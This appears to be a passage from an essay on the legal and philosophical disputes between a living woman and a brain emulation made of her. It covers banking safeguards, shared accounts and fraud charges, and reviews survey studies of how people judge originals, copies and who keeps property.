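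A key only shows who controls a chip, so the clinic's staff could sign with the emulation's key if nobody supervised them, and the original could lend her card to Paul. But keys would protect the bank against false denials. Without them, the original could borrow $50,000 by phone on Wednesday, spend it, and insist on Friday that the emulation had called. The emulation could blame her in the same way, and nobody could prove either of them wrong.

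The public keys would be of little use without a dated scan certificate signed by the clinic. The certificate should record whom the clinic scanned and when, how many files it made, which of them it has run, and which public key belongs to whom. The date lets everybody distinguish shared dealings from separate ones. If the scan began at two on Monday afternoon, both women would remember signing a loan agreement at eleven that morning, but only one would remember signing an agreement at four.

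The certificate would also protect the emulation if the original claimed that there had never been a scan and that the emulation was only a chatbot. It would protect the original as well. If a swindler used her stolen emails to build a program that claimed to be her emulation, the bank could ask to see its certificate. But the certificate only proves where the emulation came from, so a judge who thinks that the original keeps everything could accept it as accurate and still give the emulation nothing.

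Telling the bank about the scan affects who bears a later loss. Suppose the emulation moves $20,000 to a new account. Under American rules on electronic transfers, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer is liable for only a small amount. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave whoever made it her means of access and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting their instructions. The bank would argue that Ruth gave the emulation her password when she had her memory copied. Ruth would reply that she gave the clinic a scan and never gave anyone her password. If she had told the bank about the scan before the transfer, the bank couldn't have relied on its argument.

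Ruth should visit the branch on Monday with her passport and give instructions that take effect at the time of the scan. If she waits and gives notice by phone on Tuesday, the emulation could phone too and ask the bank to block the original. The bank might stop transfers above $500 for a week unless the customer appears in person, but it shouldn't freeze the account entirely, or the mortgage payment will bounce. If Ruth's agreement gives the emulation the savings, the instructions should name its new key, or these precautions would keep it from its own money.

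### One account per person

Many online services allow one account for each person and forbid customers to share their passwords. Under such terms, the emulation may use Ruth's old account if it is Ruth, but must open its own if it isn't. In the second case, logging in to her account would break a rule that it remembers agreeing to. It might also be unable to open its own account, since a service that requires customers to be eighteen could count its age from the scan, and one that bans automated users could exclude it altogether.

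The original's position is simpler, but she may also lose access to her accounts. A company that notices two people using one account at the same time, one of them from a data centre, may suspect a break-in and close the account. If the emulation logged in to look at fifteen years of photographs, the original could lose them all.

The emulation has a stronger interest in the old messages and photographs than in the account. Ruth could download everything before the scan and leave each woman a copy. The address should stay with one of them. If the original keeps it, an automatic reply could give senders the emulation's new address.

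### The charge of impersonation

If the emulation uses Ruth's name to take the $20,000, the original may want the police to charge it. They couldn't under present law, because the emulation is an object and an object can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to charge a person instead. The clinic's managers might be liable if they knew what the emulation was doing and left it connected. The original might be liable if she had arranged the transfer herself to cheat a creditor, and a law like the one proposed in Kentucky would prevent her from escaping liability by blaming the program.

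If the law recognised the emulation as a person, the charge would raise the central question of the dispute, whether the emulation is Ruth. The main federal offence of aggravated identity theft is using "a means of identification of another person" in the course of certain other crimes. The emulation would say that it used its own. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the identification belonged to somebody else, and an emulation that sincerely believes it is Ruth does not know that.

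An emulation's sincere belief that it is the original is a better defence just after the scan than a month later. When an emulation of Ruth wakes up, it may log in to her account and pay the gas bill before anyone has told it that the scan is over. It would be absurd to punish it for that. Once it has a certificate with a new name and its own key, it can no longer claim that it didn't understand what the bank wanted to know. It could still believe that it was Ruth, and say so. But if it told the bank that it was calling from home and had lost its card, it would be lying under any theory of identity, and that lie alone could support a charge of fraud.

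The original could commit the same offence. Suppose the emulation builds a practice under its new name, and a client calls the original by mistake to pay a $5,000 bill. The original knows enough about accountancy, and about how the emulation talks, to take the money without raising suspicion.

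## What people judge about originals and copies

A jury trying either woman for fraud would form a view on which of them was Ruth, and so would Paul, Carol and the bank clerk. Philosophers often appeal to such judgments. Parfit thought it clear that his replica on Mars wasn't him, and Chalmers reports that people find it natural for BioDave to keep Dave's possessions. Researchers have tested some of these claims on the public, but mostly with stories in which nobody goes on living in the original body.

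### One man on two planets

Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, asked whether people believe that one person can't be in two places at once. They ran six experiments with Americans recruited online, most with about 100 participants. In the first, set in 2450, a man called Derek lives on Earth, while his wife is on Venus and his mother is on Mars. He asks his teletransporter to let him visit both. It scans him, and a figure steps out on each planet. The two women hug the figures happily, and Derek's house on Earth is now empty.

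Of the 50 people who read this version, 70 percent said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, and 56 percent ticked both Venus and Mars when asked where he was. The results were similar for a story in which surgeons put one half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. In that story, 73 percent said that he hugged both women, and 51 percent said that he was in both recovery rooms.

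These answers fit branching identity better than they fit Parfit's view of the replica. But Derek's two successors have equally good claims, and the case includes no surviving original who wants to keep his house.

In the other four experiments, Derek needs to fetch things from both planets, usually a shirt from one and trousers from the other. Between 70 and 80 percent of participants said he fetched both. It made no difference whether the two figures stayed for a second, an hour or a week, or whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five. Weaver and Turri conclude that people will accept one person being in two places at once, even for an extended time.

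That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because all four stories end with a single man arriving back on Earth with both items. They resemble Parfit's exam, where he was happy to call both of his temporary streams of thought his own. In the first two experiments the figures stay apart, but Derek's wife and mother greet them as Derek, which may have influenced the answers. So none of the six experiments keeps the two figures apart without such a hint. The stories also don't give the two figures different beliefs or preferences, which Weaver and Turri suggest for later research.

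People give similar answers about animals and objects. Weaver and Turri describe a 2006 study by Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman in which adults imagined a device that made two duplicates of an animal and then destroyed the original's matter. Many judged that both duplicates were the original. Rips later got similar results with an iceberg that splits in two.

### Who should get the money

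Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) put the question in terms of money in *Putting your money where your self is*. Their participants imagined that an accident during hyperspace travel turned them into two people, A and B. The traveller's body, psychology, memory, friends and possessions each go to only one of the two, and the other gets a random stranger's instead. For example, A might have the traveller's body and friends while B has the memories, psychology and possessions.

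In the first study, 704 Americans divided $100,000 of insurance money between A and B. The most common answer was an equal split. On average, people gave more to whoever had the old memories or the old psychology, but having the old body made no significant difference. When one person had the old memories and the other had the old psychology, more than half of participants split the money roughly equally.

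Some participants may have wanted to be fair to two people in trouble, so in the second study, 821 Americans had to choose one heir to an inheritance that nobody could divide or sell. Having the old memories rather than a stranger's multiplied a person's odds of being chosen by about 9.5. The figure was 3.7 for psychology, 1.6 for the body and 1.45 for friends, while possessions had no clear effect. These figures imply that nearly four in five participants would choose a person with the old memories and psychology over a person with everything else.

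This agrees with older research. Strohminger (2014) cites Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) among the evidence that adults, like children, think a person's identity depends on the mind and not the body.

The original and the emulation both have Ruth's memories, so the finding that people care much more about memory than about bodies doesn't clearly favour the emulation. If memory and psychology cancel out, the weaker influences of the body and friends would decide whom people choose, and both probably favour the original. If they had the same influence as in the inheritance study, about 60 percent of people would choose the original. This is a rough guess, because no participant in either study read about two people with the same memories.

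The task also affected what people said about identity. Those who had to name a single heir identified more strongly with one of the two people, and less with the other, than those who could split the money. So jurors may become more confident that only one woman is Ruth if a judge asks them "Which of them should have the house?" than if the judge asks how to divide it.

### A hamster and its copy

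Children have judged a case closer to Ruth's, in which the original still exists. Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a hamster. Woike and colleagues report that the children expected the copy to have more of the hamster's bodily features than its mental ones. Naming the original hamster made them even less likely to think that the copy shared its memories.

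Hannah is only a few years older than these children. She might at first doubt that the emulation remembers putting her to bed, even if she sees that it has her mother's face. But the experiments don't show what the children would have thought if they had been sure the copy had all the memories. Nor did anyone in the experiments have to decide which hamster should keep the cage.

Woike and colleagues describe another study, in which adults and children as young as seven considered a living version of the ship of Theseus. One organism had all its parts replaced, one after another, and a second was built from the old parts. Participants chose the first as the continuation of the original organism. This judgment favours Ruth's original.

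### Fines, cars and spouses

The most direct evidence about property and marriage comes from *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023). In one study, 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the American population read about John, who has just received a $2,000 fine and a 20-month prison sentence for cheating on his taxes. He and a stranger, Adam, crash their cars, and surgeons save them by putting each man's brain into the other's body. Participants then said who should pay the fine, serve the sentence, drive the car and sleep with the spouse.

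| Duty or benefit | All to the man with the old mind | All to the man with the old body |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the $2,000 fine | 35% | 26% |
| Serving the 20-month sentence | 41% | 11% |
| Use of the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sleeping with John's spouse | 26% | 21% |

These figures come from the 77 percent of participants who understood that John's memories had moved with his brain. Many of the others in each row divided the matter between the two men. No answer had a majority, and people were more willing to connect prison with the mind than the car or the spouse. The question about the spouse is about who "gets to" sleep with her, so it tells us little about what people think when a husband like Paul can choose for himself.

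An earlier study by the same researchers seemed to show much stronger support for the body. In it, Jane owes $2,000 when she swaps brains with Anne, and participants said which bank account the money should come from. Of the 257 people who didn't cancel the debt, half took all of it from Jane's old account and 21 percent took all of it from Anne's. Protzko and colleagues count the first group as believing that the debt stays with Jane's body. But someone who thought Jane now lived in Anne's body could have given the same answer because they thought Jane still owned her old account.

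The researchers also compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to say that the man with John's body should pay John's fine and work the 40 hours a week that John had promised a new employer. When asked where John was, 40 percent of the professionals chose the room with his old body, compared with 32 percent of the public. Protzko and colleagues suggest that people who enforce obligations for a living prefer a test that others can easily check.

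A brain swap starts and ends with two people, so these stories have no extra claimant. Unlike a harmless scan, it also separates the old mind from the old body. Someone who thinks obligations follow the body should expect the original to repay Ruth's bank, while someone who thinks they follow the mind has no obvious way to choose between the two women. The professionals' answers therefore suggest that the bank would seek its $100,000 from the original, though nobody asked them about a copy.

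### Philosophers and people who preserve the dead

Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives uploading. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers in 2020, although not all answered every question. On teletransportation with new matter, 35 percent accepted or leaned towards survival and 40 percent towards death. On mind uploading, which the survey described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", the figures were 27 percent for survival and 54 percent for death.

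The word "replaced" rules out a surviving original, but a philosopher who thinks the emulation wouldn't be Ruth even after her brain had gone is unlikely to think it is Ruth while she is alive. The 54 percent would therefore mostly side with the original on identity, though some might still want her to support the emulation. The 27 percent could go either way, since someone who accepts the closest continuer theory can say that the emulation is Ruth only if nothing else continues her better.

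In the same survey, 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, well above the share who thought that people would survive uploading. One possible reason for the gap is doubt that an emulation would be conscious. Only 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and the uploading question didn't specify that the emulation would be. A philosopher could therefore have answered "death" because they doubted that a computer could be conscious, and still think that a conscious emulation would have a good claim to be Ruth.

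People who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, are much more optimistic. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them what they thought of emulation as a way of reviving them. Those who didn't want to be preserved answered about someone they knew. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be revival and allow the person's experience to continue. Five at least leaned against it, and one was unsure.

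The sample of 22 people is very small, and more than half of the 46 people invited didn't reply. The researchers recruited participants through a biostasis conference and professional networks, and they acknowledge that people who join the field are likely to be hopeful about it. They also mention a 2023 survey of cryonicists in which about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. A preserved person has no other way of living to compare with emulation, so someone may welcome it as a way back from death without wanting to give half her house to an emulation made while she is healthy.

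One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic, and an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was. This matters for Ruth because neither reaction is independent evidence about who the emulation is. Each repeats an opinion the person held before the scan.

### Moving a mind or making a copy

The wording of a story can favour one side. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, a 2025 study of young people in China, told participants that digital life means "transferring" a person's consciousness and memories into a computer. It added that the result has autonomous consciousness, and gave the example of a film in which a scientist saves his daughter this way. Anyone who accepts that description has already accepted that the daughter herself goes into the computer. The answers can show how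 attractive people find the idea, but not what they would think if the original daughter also survived outside the computer.

Bernard Williams predicted this sort of effect in 1970. He thought people would judge the same events differently depending on whether a storyteller described them as moving a person into a new body or as putting new memories into an old one. Woike and colleagues report that later experiments confirmed his prediction. A lawyer for Ruth's emulation would therefore say that the clinic moved her mind to a server while also leaving it at home, and the original's lawyer would say that the clinic gave a program her memories. However, different wording doesn't always change people's judgments. Protzko and colleagues found no consistent difference between calling their operation a brain swap and calling it a body swap.

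The phrase "the same person" is also ambiguous. *One—But Not the Same* discusses a man who has changed so much since boyhood that we might deny he is the same person. Yet if we tell his whole story using "he", we are still talking about one man. Protzko and colleagues found something similar when 289 Americans read about a woman who borrows $10,000 and then needs replacement brain tissue. Participants thought she changed much more if the operation destroyed her conscience than if it made her forget how to swim. But 87 percent overall said she still owed the loan, and the kind of loss did not affect that answer. A witness who calls the emulation "a different person" may likewise mean only that living on a server has changed it.

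Protzko and colleagues asked about the fine, prison, the car and the spouse in random order, and found that earlier questions affected later answers in inconsistent ways. For example, someone who has just sent one man to prison may feel that the same man should get the car as compensation. They therefore reported only each person's first answer.

### What spouses and lenders would expect

These studies can help predict which rules people would put up with. If most people thought a living original should lose nothing, a law that gave half of her savings to the emulation would probably lead many to avoid scans or hide them. The frequent equal splits in the insurance study suggest that people might accept some sharing, at least when the money is compensation that neither person has yet received, but they may think it much worse to take $300,000 from a woman who already has it.

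Surveys could also help to interpret old agreements. Courts often ask what the parties to a contract would reasonably have understood by its words, so a survey of lenders might show whether they would take "the borrower" to include an emulation. A survey of married people could do the same for promises between spouses. A legislature could use it to infer what Paul probably thought he was agreeing to at his wedding, though a judge could ask him directly.

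A majority can still be wrong about who is entitled to what. Most of Weaver and Turri's participants accepted that Derek was in two places, but none of them had to answer the argument from transitivity. If the emulation did earn half of Ruth's savings, a survey showing that the public dislikes software wouldn't cancel its claim. Nozick's theory makes a limited exception by letting each person's view of herself help determine who she will be, but the view that counts is Ruth's on Monday, not that of 821 other people.

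A study that fitted her case better would keep the original alive, tell participants that the emulation is conscious, and ask about the house, the job, the debt and the marriage separately, in random order. It could also vary who is judging. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme for testing AI imitations of particular people, proposes comparing different judges and varying how long and how deeply they interact with the imitation. Researchers could tell some participants that they have woken up at home, others that they have woken up on a server, and others that they are Paul or the lender. If those told they were at home mostly wanted to keep everything and those told they were on the server mostly wanted half, the answers would reflect self-interest more than common sense.
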